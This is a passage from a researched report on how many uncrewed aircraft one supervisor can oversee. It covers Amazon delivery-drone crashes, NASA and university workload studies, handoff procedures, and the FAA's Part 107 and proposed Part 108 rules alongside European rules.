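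| About 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstructions |
| 7:30 to 8:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 9:47:24 | The first drone leaves the delivery center |
| 9:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 9:56:25 | The second drone leaves |
| 9:58:04 | It begins to descend from about 200 feet |
| 9:58:08 | Contact ends at about 60 feet, 160 feet east of the crane |

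Amazon's crews scanned the surroundings twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crane was on the site during the morning scan, but nobody had raised it yet. It then stood near the route for almost two hours before the first collision, which happened about two hours before the next scan.

The drones' planned height was about 200 feet, and the crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet, which would have left almost no margin. The crane operator thought the drones hit the boom lower down, between 150 and 165 feet. That doesn't match the first drone's recorded height, and the files contain no explanation for the difference.

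The crane operator felt the first impact, stopped work and was still examining the damage when the second drone arrived. Someone on the ground therefore knew about the danger more than seven minutes before the second drone took off, and a pause in flights at any time in those seven minutes would have kept it on the ground. The files give no probable cause and do not record what Amazon's pilot knew, how many drones the pilot was supervising, or whether the software raised an alert when the first drone was lost.

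A pilot could have done little for the first drone. A crane does not broadcast its position as an aircraft does, so it would not appear on a traffic map like the one Wing's pilots use. The first drone's disappearance was a warning of danger to the second, but an ambiguous one, since a drone can also vanish from the screen when its link fails.

Amazon stopped its Arizona deliveries the next day and said it would resume them the day after, according to Shepardson (2025), in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*. Particle News' *Amazon restarts Tolleson drone deliveries after two MK30s hit crane* reports that Amazon's own review found no fault in the system and that the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes seemed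 to indicate "a systemic problem".

Both descriptions can be right. Each drone may have worked as designed, but the two drones relied on the same morning scan and flew toward the same crane. A second collision so soon after the first would have been very unlikely if their failures had been independent. When drones share a blind spot, however, one collision makes another likely because nothing has changed for the next drone.

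The harm then depends on how often drones leave and how soon somebody stops them. At Tolleson, the two drones left nine minutes apart. If Amazon had been sending a drone along that route every minute, eight more would have left in between. A delay of this length is plausible, since three of Wing's pilots took more than five and a half minutes to act on a change in the weather.

Software could shorten the delay by automatically closing a route when a drone disappears on it and keeping it closed until a person finds out why. The FAA already requires Percepto's inspection flights to stop after certain events. Some of the stops would be unnecessary, and customers would wait longer for their orders. But a stopped delivery drone is usually still in its nest, so stopping it is close to the cheap, simple shutdown that Bainbridge recommended.

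### Shared software and hidden cables

The drones' software can also create a blind spot. On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 on a test flight in Pendleton, Oregon, cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, attributes the shutdowns to false readings from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The readings caused the software to register a landing while the drones were still in the air. Amazon's previous model had a backup sensor that the MK30 lacked.

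The Watchkeeper that dived into the runway at Boscombe Down had also mistaken a point in the air for the ground. In Amazon's fleet, though, one software update can introduce the same error in every aircraft. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the board's finding that a recent software update caused a wrong altitude indication. Bloomberg also traced the fault to the update, reporting that it had made rain more likely to confuse the sensors, but FLYING notes that the final report recorded no rain in the area that day.

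An object falling freely from 217 feet reaches the ground in less than four seconds, so even a pilot assigned to that drone alone would have had almost no chance of restarting the propellers in time. As in Arizona, a person could help by keeping the next drone from flying. Testing an update on a few aircraft first would limit the damage even if nobody reacted quickly, and these crashes at least happened at a test range.

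Pilots also still make mistakes. After a test accident at Pendleton in February 2025, the NTSB (2025) listed the pilot's control of the aircraft and the effect of ground equipment among its findings.

More accidents followed once Amazon expanded its service. In November 2025 an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's backyard, then landed by itself with damaged propellers. In February 2026 another drone apparently hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. It caused little damage, according to AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* (2026).

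These accidents can't show whether delivery drones are more dangerous when one pilot supervises many of them without the number of flights and the number of drones each pilot was supervising at the time. Amazon's drones had passed 100 deliveries in 2023, and by November 2025 the company had not published a newer total. Wing and Zipline had together made more than 2 million deliveries by then, but with different aircraft and procedures, so Amazon's record is a poor guide to theirs.

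On 20 November 2026, a year and two days after the accident in Waco, an MK30 delivered a package in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. As it climbed away, it hit a fiber-optic cable and lost a propeller. It came down on a neighbor's roof and became tangled in power lines, and the electricity company had to cut the power to remove it, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. Nobody was hurt. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports that the FAA opened an investigation.

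The cause of the Michigan crash was not yet known, but as in Waco, the drone had finished its delivery and hit a cable while climbing. At Tolleson, a pilot or software had about seven minutes to keep the second drone away from the crane. After Waco, Amazon had a year to make its drones better at avoiding cables. Cables are a harder problem than a known crane because pausing one route doesn't protect drones from a cable over a backyard in another state. Amazon would have to improve the sensors, maps or choice of delivery spots across its fleet.

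## Three or four larger aircraft per supervisor, 2019 to 2026

Researchers and companies working on uncrewed cargo planes, firefighting aircraft and air taxis mostly plan for three to five aircraft per supervisor. A pilot supervising delivery drones can pause departures, and a drone in trouble can land on a clear patch of ground. These options don't help much with a cargo plane the size of a Cessna 208 or a small regional airliner, which needs a runway to land and burns fuel while it circles. An air taxi can land vertically, but it needs a large enough space and may have passengers on board.

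Larger aircraft also share busy airspace with crewed ones. Many would fly under instrument flight rules (IFR), which require them to follow routes that air traffic controllers have cleared. Controllers give most instructions by voice, and the pilot has to answer. *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* (Lacher, 2025) reports that a working group convened by NASA saw these conversations as a potential barrier to supervising several aircraft at once.

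If an air traffic controller calls each aircraft every two minutes and each exchange takes 10 seconds, the pilot spends 8 percent of the time on the radio with one aircraft, 25 percent with three and 83 percent with ten. With ten, radio calls alone would put the pilot above the 70 percent level that Cummings and Mitchell warned about. Even with three, about one call in six would arrive while the pilot was talking about another aircraft. Controllers of different areas use different radio frequencies, so one can't hear that the pilot is busy talking to another.

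Lacher's group discussed ways to avoid most of these calls but did not recommend any of them. In one, controllers would approve areas in advance where aircraft would use their own technology to keep clear of traffic.

### Avoiding traffic with one, three and five aircraft

Detect and avoid means finding other air traffic and staying clear of it. *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, describes a 2019 simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center that tested whether pilots could still do this while controlling several aircraft. Fifteen active-duty drone pilots each flew one, three and five simulated MQ-9s, in varying order, for 40 minutes at a time. They sent the aircraft to circle over points on a map for four or five minutes each and coordinated route changes with a retired air traffic controller. Six times in each session,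 an aircraft was on course to get too close to other traffic unless the pilot acted.

The software predicted the paths of nearby aircraft and gave two kinds of alert that required action. A yellow alert left time to talk to the controller first, and a red one called for an immediate maneuver. Colored bands marked the headings and altitudes to avoid. The main map showed alerts for only one of the pilot's aircraft at a time, so the pilot had to click on another aircraft before steering it.

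| Measure | One aircraft | Three aircraft | Five aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from alert to first maneuver | 12 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Losses of safe separation | 0 of 86 conflicts | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Average time off course after a maneuver | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Average extra time spent circling | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Average number of circling tasks completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

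The pilots avoided traffic almost as well with five aircraft as with one. The slower average response came mainly from events in which two of a pilot's aircraft had alerts at once. The pilot usually dealt with the aircraft on the main map first, after about 17 seconds, and with the other after about 30 seconds. Some pilots did not notice the second alert until it turned red. Only one of the three losses of separation came from a late response. In the other two, the pilot avoided the traffic and then turned back toward the route too soon.

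Performance fell much more on tasks that had no alert. No sound played when an aircraft had passed the traffic and could return to its route, or when it had circled for long enough. With five aircraft, the pilots left each one circling for an average of three and a half minutes too long. Cummings and Mitchell measured the same kind of unnoticed waiting. These delays also reduced the benefit of a larger fleet. The second and third aircraft each added about 3.2 completed tasks, while the fourth and fifth each added about 1.7.

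The pilots said they could comfortably manage about three aircraft at most. That limit partly reflects the equipment, because software could easily time the circling and send each aircraft to its next point. The test also left out the hardest combinations, since traffic conflicts never coincided with urgent camera tasks and the scripted problems did not include an aircraft failure.

### MPATH: from one drone to a picture of ten

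NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia used small drones as stand-ins for air taxis. Its ground control software, MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans), lets researchers change the display and record how operators use it.

Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues (2023), in *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, began with operators who each had one drone. Six flew simulated aircraft and seven flew real ones. They liked the software overall but complained of frequent unnecessary alerts. One operator reported not noticing a lost link until after the flight. Another noticed a lost link and then learned that this was normal. If harmless alerts are common with one drone, adding drones will multiply them.

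In a 2022 trial, one operator controlled a real drone and a simulated one at the same time. The team concluded that operators should be able to switch aircraft with one click, but should have to confirm which aircraft they had selected before sending a command, because they could otherwise send it to the wrong one. The operator was one of the researchers, so the trial was useful for finding design problems but provided little evidence about workload.

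The Langley team later flew five drones at once, each with its own supervisor, and then simulated several aircraft per supervisor. Aerospace America reports that operators consistently said they could not monitor several at once and would need automation to do more of the routine work. After seeing still pictures of a display with ten aircraft, the operators expected that ten would leave them much less attention for the rest of the ground station. The researchers concluded that going from four to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface.

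Participants judged a picture of ten aircraft rather than supervising them, so the results do not show whether performance would fall at five aircraft, at nine, or not at all with a better display. A consultant who heard the presentation nonetheless took it as evidence that more than four aircraft would be problematic.

In *Vertiport Management from Simulation to Flight*, Unverricht, Buck and colleagues (2024) studied five people who managed landing pads in the same flight program, at a combined rate of 60 real and simulated flights an hour. Time pressure was one of the managers' most common complaints, but it arose only when something unexpected required them to act, such as a hazard on a pad. One manager lost track of aircraft while closing the pads.

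A supervisor who deals with one aircraft may similarly lose track of the others. *NASA Study* (Chancey and Politowicz, 2024) describes a planned experiment on this with 30 people. Participants watch recordings of two or four air taxis, and a memory task interrupts them, much as a radio call or a fault might. The recording then stops and they answer questions about the aircraft. The slides also describe an earlier experiment in which students watched up to three videos of vehicles. Interrupted students reported basic facts roughly as well as uninterrupted students, but understood less of what those facts meant.

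### Four firefighting aircraft

Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* (2025) describes a more demanding simulation, led by Julie Adams. Certified pilots supervised four large uncrewed aircraft that dropped water or retardant on a wildfire near Sisters, Oregon. The aircraft followed planned routes, but the pilot had to start each takeoff and change the route to avoid other traffic.

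An "air boss", who coordinated the aircraft over the fire, gave orders by radio. To obey an order to take off, the pilot selected the right aircraft, armed it, sent the command, and held down a radio button to confirm. The airport had no control tower, so the pilot also had to listen to crewed aircraft in the area and keep clear of them. If an order arrived while the pilot was steering around one of these aircraft, the pilot might not take it in.

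The university reports that pilots successfully supervised four aircraft even in complex situations. Their performance fell when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two intruders appeared at the same time far apart. A pilot can't watch two distant parts of the map at once, and has to remember one conflict while solving the other. Monk's pilots had the same difficulty when two of their own aircraft needed help at once.

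The university's account does not give the number of pilots, the size of the decline or the standard for success. It is therefore better evidence of which situations are difficult than that four aircraft are safe. The comparison also did not include one or two aircraft, so the decline might have happened with a smaller fleet too.

### Three air taxis on instrument routes

Wisk, a California company developing an air taxi with no pilot on board, wants one supervisor for every three aircraft. According to AIN (2026), the company considers this ratio essential to affordable fares. Compared with one supervisor per aircraft, it cuts the labor cost of supervision by two-thirds. Adding a fourth aircraft per supervisor would save only another 8 percent of the original cost, which helps explain why Wisk doesn't aim for ten.

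In July 2026 Wisk (2026) announced that it had tested the ratio in a simulation with NASA. The teams linked Wisk's laboratory to Future Flight Central, a full-scale simulated airport at Ames with a view in every direction. The three aircraft flew set instrument routes linking two Bay Area airports, Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin, and shared the simulated airspace with conventional traffic. According to Aerospace Testing International, Wisk's supervisors talked with air traffic controllers during both normal flights and emergencies, and the controllers used their existing tools and procedures.

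This set-up dealt directly with the radio problem, and the teams recorded how quickly supervisors answered and how long tasks were delayed. They also measured situation awareness and workload, using the NASA-TLX and the Bedford scale, on which pilots rate their spare capacity. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) lists the same measures, but neither article gives the results.

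Wisk said the simulation gave evidence that the ratio was feasible. Without the results, outsiders can't tell whether supervisors coped easily or missed calls whenever an emergency occurred. The routes also connected just two airports, so a supervisor had to learn the weather, traffic and procedures of only one area. Supervising three flights in three regions would probably be harder.

### Handing over an aircraft in trouble

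Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) describes Langley's method for m:N flights, which hands an "unhealthy" aircraft to one person, who can then concentrate on it alone. The method also takes into account how quickly someone can fix the problem and whether it needs sustained attention.

Wolter and Davikoff, in *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, asked 13 pilots, controllers and a dispatcher to work through such handoffs for NASA in May 2022. The group talked through 25 scenarios without flying them. Its suggestions can be combined into a procedure. Suppose three pilots each supervise three cargo planes and one of the first pilot's planes develops falling oil pressure:

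1. The first pilot reports the problem, while the other two planes continue on their routes.
2. The team picks a receiver who knows the area and has enough spare capacity. Software could suggest candidates, but the receiver should be able to review the flight before accepting.
3. The first pilot briefs the receiver with a checklist that software has already filled in. It covers the plane's position, altitude and speed, past and expected clearances, faults, nearby traffic and, if necessary, the cargo.
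4. Both pilots check the entries, and the receiver takes control.
5. The receiver deals with the controller and the fault, and handles no other aircraft.

Earlier accidents suggest that the checklist should also require the operator taking control to confirm the control settings and the stored lost-link plan. At Nogales, the settings differed between the two consoles. The MQ-9 lost in 2017 still had the previous crew's lost-link plan.

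Most of the pilots in the NASA discussions initially preferred the opposite arrangement, in which the first pilot keeps the faulty plane and hands off the healthy ones. They reasoned that a healthy flight takes less time to explain and that the first pilot already understands the fault. They made an exception for a healthy plane approaching a busy airport, which might be harder to hand off than a faulty one in quiet airspace.

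Passing on the troubled plane takes one handoff if a standby pilot is free. Otherwise, the receiving pilot has to hand off three healthy planes first, which brings the total to four. If the first pilot keeps the troubled plane, the team needs only two handoffs, one to each colleague. The participants wanted to use staff efficiently, so they did not favor standby pilots, but not having them makes Langley's method harder to carry out quickly.

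Either way, the other pilots end up with more work. If *m* pilots share *N* aircraft and *k* aircraft each need a pilot's full attention, the number left for each remaining pilot is:

healthy aircraft per remaining pilot = (N − k) / (m − k)

In the example, one failure leaves two pilots with four healthy aircraft each. If two aircraft fail together, the third pilot has seven. A third failure leaves nobody for the other six. A team of ten with 30 aircraft copes much better, because two failures leave the other eight pilots with an average of 3.5 each. But a larger team may cover more airspace, which makes it harder to find a pilot who knows the area to take over an aircraft. A storm or radio failure could also affect many of the aircraft at once.

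The participants discussed sharing tasks as an alternative to a full handoff. A colleague could take over the radio or another demanding job for a few minutes while the pilot kept control of the aircraft, but the two would then have to keep each other informed. The participants could not agree on when legal responsibility should pass from one pilot to the other.

### Does the task explain the low ratios?

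Michael Politowicz, one of the MPATH researchers, told Aerospace America that the number of aircraft one operator can monitor depends on what the operator has to do. Adams made a similar argument to the working group in July 2025. According to Aptima's summary, communication requirements affected workload and performance, but the number of aircraft did not.

The contrast between Adams's studies supports this. Pilots in her study with Wing had a light workload with an average of 76 delivery drones in the air, whereas four firefighting aircraft could be difficult to supervise. Both groups had to deal with two other aircraft at once, but Wing's pilots only had to watch them, while the firefighting pilots had to change routes and answer the radio. The two studies also used different pilots, software and displays, so the radio may not explain the whole difference.

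The number of aircraft still matters. Monk's pilots had the same duties for each aircraft, but the extra circling time increased more than thirteenfold when they went from one aircraft to five. An additional aircraft takes little attention if it seldom needs an individual decision, as at Wing, but a cargo plane adds its own clearances, radio calls and traffic. To separate the effect of the number of aircraft from that of the duties each one brings, researchers could have the same pilots supervise 4 and then 12 aircraft, with and without radio duties.

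Besides workload, the consequences of a late response are a reason for caution. A delivery company may lose a package, but an air taxi's passengers could die, so a delay that is acceptable for a delivery drone may be too long for an air taxi. In the fan-out equation, this means a shorter neglect time and fewer aircraft per person, even if air taxi and delivery drone supervisors are equally busy.

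## The rules on one pilot and several aircraft, 2016 to 2026

In the United States, a pilot may fly only one small commercial drone at a time unless the government approves more. This limit is in section 107.35 of Part 107, the FAA's rule for drones weighing less than 55 pounds, which took effect in August 2016. The section also bars anyone from serving as pilot in command or visual observer (a helper who keeps the drone in sight) for more than one drone at a time. The limit applies to automated flights too, so a pilot who sends two drones along stored routes with one tap breaks the rule.

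The FAA can waive the limit if the applicant shows that it can fly safely under the waiver's conditions. Part 107 sets no maximum number of drones, workload score or response time for such a waiver, so the conditions are the best guide to what the agency wants. For example, the FAA requires Percepto to use geofences and backup landing systems. These limit the harm if a pilot reacts late, but they are much weaker evidence that the pilot will react in time.

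Much of the industry came to depend on exceptions. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, lists farming, package delivery and aerial surveying among the work that companies do under waivers or exemptions. (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight", or out of the pilot's view.)

### What the FAA learned from the A26 study

The FAA paid a group of universities to find out what it would need to know before relaxing the limit. Adams, Uriarte, Sanchez and colleagues carried out the project, called A26, for ASSURE, the FAA's university research alliance for drones, and describe it in *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022).

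The review began with about 200 papers and kept about 100. The experiments used groups of 2 to 20 vehicles, and none flew real aircraft on missions like those companies were planning. Researchers relied heavily on questionnaires about workload and trust, and seldom counted collisions, lost aircraft or airspace violations. Most studied cruising flight and ignored takeoff and landing. Participants generally had no drone pilot's certificate.

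The team then analyzed two jobs in detail. In one, a supervisor in a control room watched up to 100 delivery drones, each making a separate delivery. In the other, a supervisor outdoors directed up to 11 drones of two kinds, some dropping small spheres to start controlled fires along a ridge and others watching the results. The researchers listed the ways a supervisor could go wrong at each step and traced them to possible causes. They found 78 possible causes of bad decisions, of which 18 involved automation. Four of those 18 were hardware or software failures, and the other 14 came from people trusting the automation too much or too little, or misunderstanding it.

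The FAA could not tell from this analysis what to regulate first. Each of the nine kinds of remedy, from display design to staff selection, might help with any of the six classes of error, and the team had no data on how often the errors happen.

For the delivery job, the team ran 8,875 simulated shifts in IMPRINT Pro, the program that later greatly overestimated the workload of Wing's pilots. The length of shifts and breaks made no significant difference to the modeled workload. The number of drones and the number launched together had significant effects, though most were small. The result for the number of drones is partly circular, because the researchers built the model so that each extra drone added some work.

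The model also included a lost link, a mid-air collision and an airspace emergency. In the best case, the supervisor immediately passed the affected drones to a colleague who dealt only with unexpected events. In the worst case, the supervisor handled the problem alone. Handing over a drone that had lost its link or collided added less work than dealing with it. During the airspace emergency, the workload fell in both cases because the supervisor had fewer drones left to watch. The workload score can therefore fall on a day when many drones have had to land early. The model also assumed that a supervisor finished with one event before returning to the other drones. It never included two events at once, which is when pilots in several simulators had the most trouble.

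In the fire-lighting model, the supervisor was often overloaded with only four drones. Based on its field experience, the team thought this result was too pessimistic.

Industry experts expected each delivery drone to have an unexpected event about once a week, and expected software to handle most of them. If a tenth of the events needed a person, a company flying 5,000 drones would have about 71 of these a day. The team therefore proposed a specialist to handle unexpected events across a large region, and a "watch supervisor" to look out for distracted colleagues. With these extra staff, a company with 100 drones per supervisor would need more than one person for every 100 drones.

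The original plan included a simulator experiment with human participants, but the team dropped it in September 2021 to do more modeling, partly because no suitable system was available. A26 therefore produced no measurements of people and no maximum number of drones. The researchers called for tests with real aircraft and trained supervisors, and wrote that the FAA would have to fill the gaps in knowledge before it could lift the ban in section 107.35. Adams's later study with Wing produced some measurements of people, but only in a simulator.

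### The Part 108 proposal

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes flights at or below 400 feet by aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds. Companies with lower-risk flights and limited fleets would need a permit, which the agency could issue promptly. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, which would require a thorough review.

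The proposal would replace the pilot with two other jobs. DroneXL (2025) quotes the agency's reasoning that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" as drones become more autonomous. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation and for the staff's training. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* that companies would appoint flight coordinators "as needed", so some flights might not have one.

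Nilsson describes this as a move from the individual pilot to the company, which is broadly right, though one named person would still carry much of the responsibility. According to Pilot Institute, a training company, the FAA describes the operations supervisor as "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" safe and secure operation. Part 107 uses nearly the same words for the pilot in command, but the supervisor would be a manager who might not be watching any of the flights.

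Flight coordinators would have limited access to the controls and would use simplified commands instead of flying by hand. They could not take over with a stick when the software failed, so Bainbridge's remedy of regular practice at hand control would no longer apply. The FAA asked the public whether five hours of supervised experience would be enough, and would let people gain it in training instead of on real operations.

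The proposal sets no general numerical limit on aircraft per coordinator. Under section 108.210(b), as Nilsson summarizes it, a coordinator may not manage more aircraft than they can safely handle, judged by FAA-approved standards. The limit must hold in both emergencies and normal flight. The agency's fact sheet instead describes a case-by-case evaluation of proposals to fly several drones. Both descriptions could be accurate if a company proposed a number, tested it against an approved standard and submitted the result. But a company might be able to show compliance with an approved standard routinely, while the outcome of a case-by-case review depends on the FAA's judgment.

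Specialists disagree about what the draft allows. *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, a commentary from the trade publication Autonomy Global, interprets it as letting one person supervise a whole fleet in some operations but only one drone under the more restrictive permits. The FAA's fact sheet does not mention that limit.

Permits would also cap the number of aircraft a company may fly, in some cases at 100, but would not set how many coordinators must oversee them. A company with 100 drones might employ ten coordinators with ten drones each, or try to persuade the FAA that two coordinators are enough.

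Companies would have to record the date, time and duration of every flight and the staff assigned to it, which could help settle how many aircraft one coordinator should handle. From these records, an investigator could count how many flights a coordinator had at the time of an accident. The public files on Amazon's collisions in Arizona lack this information. Companies would also have to report precautionary landings, lost communications and damage above $500, so the FAA could compare the rates of these events at different ratios of aircraft to coordinators.

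The FAA sent the final Part 108 rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026, but missed Congress's 7 December deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The rule was still under review the next morning, and Part 107 remained in force.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union also judges most flights beyond the pilot's sight case by case. Regulation (EU) 2019/947, which has applied since the end of 2020, puts them in a "specific" category, in which the operating organization must assess the risks and usually needs an authorization from the national aviation authority. The standard assessment method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The applicant first scores the danger to people on the ground, using the aircraft's size and speed and the number of people below, and then the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. The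 two scores together give a level from I to VI. At higher levels, the applicant needs stronger evidence that it meets a list of safety objectives.

The number of aircraft per pilot is considered under the objectives about people, not in the basic scores. One such objective is that the control station should not confuse the crew or tire them unreasonably, and an applicant who wants one pilot to fly ten drones has to show that this remains true with ten. The EU's aviation safety agency also publishes ready-made assessments for common kinds of flight, and one of them, PDRA-G01, allows each pilot a single aircraft. In practice, as under Part 107, flying more than one aircraft per pilot requires extra justification.

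Britain kept the European regulation after leaving the EU and has since amended it. In April 2025 the Civil Aviation Authority introduced a British version of the method, UK SORA, so applicants there also have to justify the number of aircraft per pilot, which the rules don't set.

Unlike Part 108, European law requires the organization operating the aircraft to name a remote pilot for each flight, unless the flight is autonomous, meaning that the pilot cannot intervene. The EU's basic aviation law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, allows a remote pilot simply to monitor an automatic flight, but the pilot must be able to intervene and change the aircraft's course at any time. An order to land probably meets this requirement, but a command that only stops new departures probably doesn't, because it doesn't affect aircraft already in the air.

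Liability for damage is separate from responsibility for the flight. EU countries apply their own liability laws, and Germany's makes the keeper of an aircraft liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault. Britain's Civil Aviation Act 1982 generally makes the owner liable on the same basis. Someone whose roof is damaged by a drone can therefore claim against the company without showing that a supervisor was careless. In Britain, the supervisor may still be prosecuted, because it is an offense to recklessly or negligently endanger people or property with an aircraft. In the United States, state law generally decides who pays, and employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence at work.

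### A fixed ratio or a safety case

A regulator could avoid much of this case-by-case argument by setting a fixed ratio of aircraft to pilots. But the loudest dispute over Part 108 has been about which aircraft must give way, and most groups' views on a fixed ratio have to be inferred from their other demands.

Delivery companies have the most to lose from a low limit on drones per pilot. Margaret Nagle of Wing argues in *A rule for the future* that any new rule must let approved operations continue and grow, which a ratio below the ones already in use would prevent. The drone industry's main association, AUVSI, wants requirements to match the risk of each operation, according to Ryan, which is an argument against a single limit for everyone. But companies also dislike slow individual reviews. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), in its summary of comments on the proposal, reports a request for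 criteria that companies could apply themselves instead of seeking approval for each flight area. *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, a trade article in Autonomy Global, proposes a definition of "scalable" operations that starts at 50 drones at once, which would give the industry a minimum to aim for.

The unions want stricter rules for the person supervising the drones. The Transportation Trades Department (TTD), a coalition of 39 American transport unions, endorsed the comments of the main airline pilots' union. In *FAA Must Prioritize Safety* (2025), TTD argues that pilots on the ground keep many of their responsibilities, so supervisors should have training and certification equivalent to a commercial pilot's. The coalition considers five hours of supervised experience too little and points out that airlines and charter companies require at least 25 hours on paying flights with a check pilot.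 It does not ask for a limit on drones per person. Its proposal would make each supervisor more expensive, which would give companies a stronger reason to assign more aircraft to each one.

Objections from crewed aviation bear indirectly on how many aircraft one pilot may fly. Under the proposal, a drone would have right of way over a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position, except in certain areas, such as around airports. AOPA (2025), the private pilots' association, replies that the pilots of those aircraft can't avoid drones they can't see. It cites a 2017 study from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, in which the modeled chance of a pilot spotting a small drone was far below 50 percent, and well under 10 percent for the types hobbyists often fly. AOPA wants every drone flying beyond its pilot's sight to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast their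 position.

This requirement would matter more for safety than a modest change in the ratio. If a crop duster with no transmitter flies toward a delivery route, it does not appear on the supervisor's map, so the supervisor is unaware of it whether overseeing one drone or 50. Reducing the ratio helps only when the supervisor has a warning but too little time to act on it for every drone.

Researchers have not given a number either, because it depends too much on the task. A limit of 4 drones, taken from police work, would rule out inspection flights that the FAA already allows with 30, while a limit of 30 would let a police pilot follow far more emergencies than anyone could watch. A fixed ratio is easy for an inspector to check and hard for a company to evade, but it would need a different value for each kind of work.

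In case-by-case review, the FAA has no common scale for comparing companies' tests. A26 found no validated measure of how well people manage several drones at once and no agreed list of the tasks involved, so two companies can submit tests that differ in difficulty. Companies also choose their own test scenarios, and uneventful ones are the easiest to pass.

A better safety case would start with the worst plausible demand. If a storm affects every drone at once, a supervisor working alone can reach all those that need help in time only if the fleet is no larger than this:

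largest fleet = shortest safe wait / (time to help one drone × share that need help)

If each drone has 20 minutes of battery left and needs two minutes of help to land, one supervisor can handle at most 10. The limit rises to 100 if nine in ten can land by themselves. If only eight in ten can, a supervisor with 100 drones has 40 minutes of work, and half of the drones that need help run out of power before they get it. The acceptable ratio therefore depends heavily on how reliably the drones can operate without help in bad conditions, which a company can test without measuring anyone's workload. These limits hold only if the supervisor starts at once and makes no mistakes, so a cautious regulator would allow fewer drones.

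### Blame when the only commands are pause and land

It is fair to blame a supervisor for ignoring a clear warning if an available command would have prevented the harm and there was time to use it. The pilot at Nogales skipped a checklist that would have kept the engine running. A delivery supervisor with two commands will seldom have such a direct way to prevent an accident.

No one could fairly blame a supervisor for the Amazon drones that lost power over Oregon, or for the first one to hit the crane in Arizona. The second Arizona drone is a harder case, because a pause after the first collision would have kept it on the ground. If the screen showed a distinct alarm and the supervisor let flights continue, the supervisor would deserve some blame. If it showed an ordinary lost link, the kind that usually resolves itself, much more of the responsibility would belong to the company that designed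 the alert and the procedure.

The same reasoning applies to the Wing pilots who were slow to act on the weather report. Checking the weather was part of their job, but when half of a trained group misses the same thing, replacing one of them is unlikely to fix the problem.

The commands also carry risks. An immediate landing may put a drone on a road, and a pause delays every customer's order. A supervisor who expects criticism for each unnecessary pause will wait for more evidence, and the next drone may leave in the meantime. An organization that blames supervisors for late pauses should therefore accept that some early pauses will be unnecessary.

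Coordinators do not usually choose how many drones they oversee. If two emergencies coincide and a coordinator with 40 drones reaches only one in time, the main question is why the company thought 40 was safe. Section 108.210(b) would help here because it requires the number to be manageable in an emergency. It would be reasonable to hold the operations supervisor responsible for that number, for training and for the alerts, provided that person can ground the fleet or hire more staff. A supervisor who has final authority in title but no control over staffing would be as unable as the coordinator to correct an unsafe workload.

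It is fairer to blame individuals for mistakes when their instructions were clear. But software can follow a precise instruction, such as pausing a route whenever a drone disappears from it, faster than a person can. Once the company automates that task, the coordinator is left with the ambiguous cases, where it is hardest to say afterward that they should have known better.
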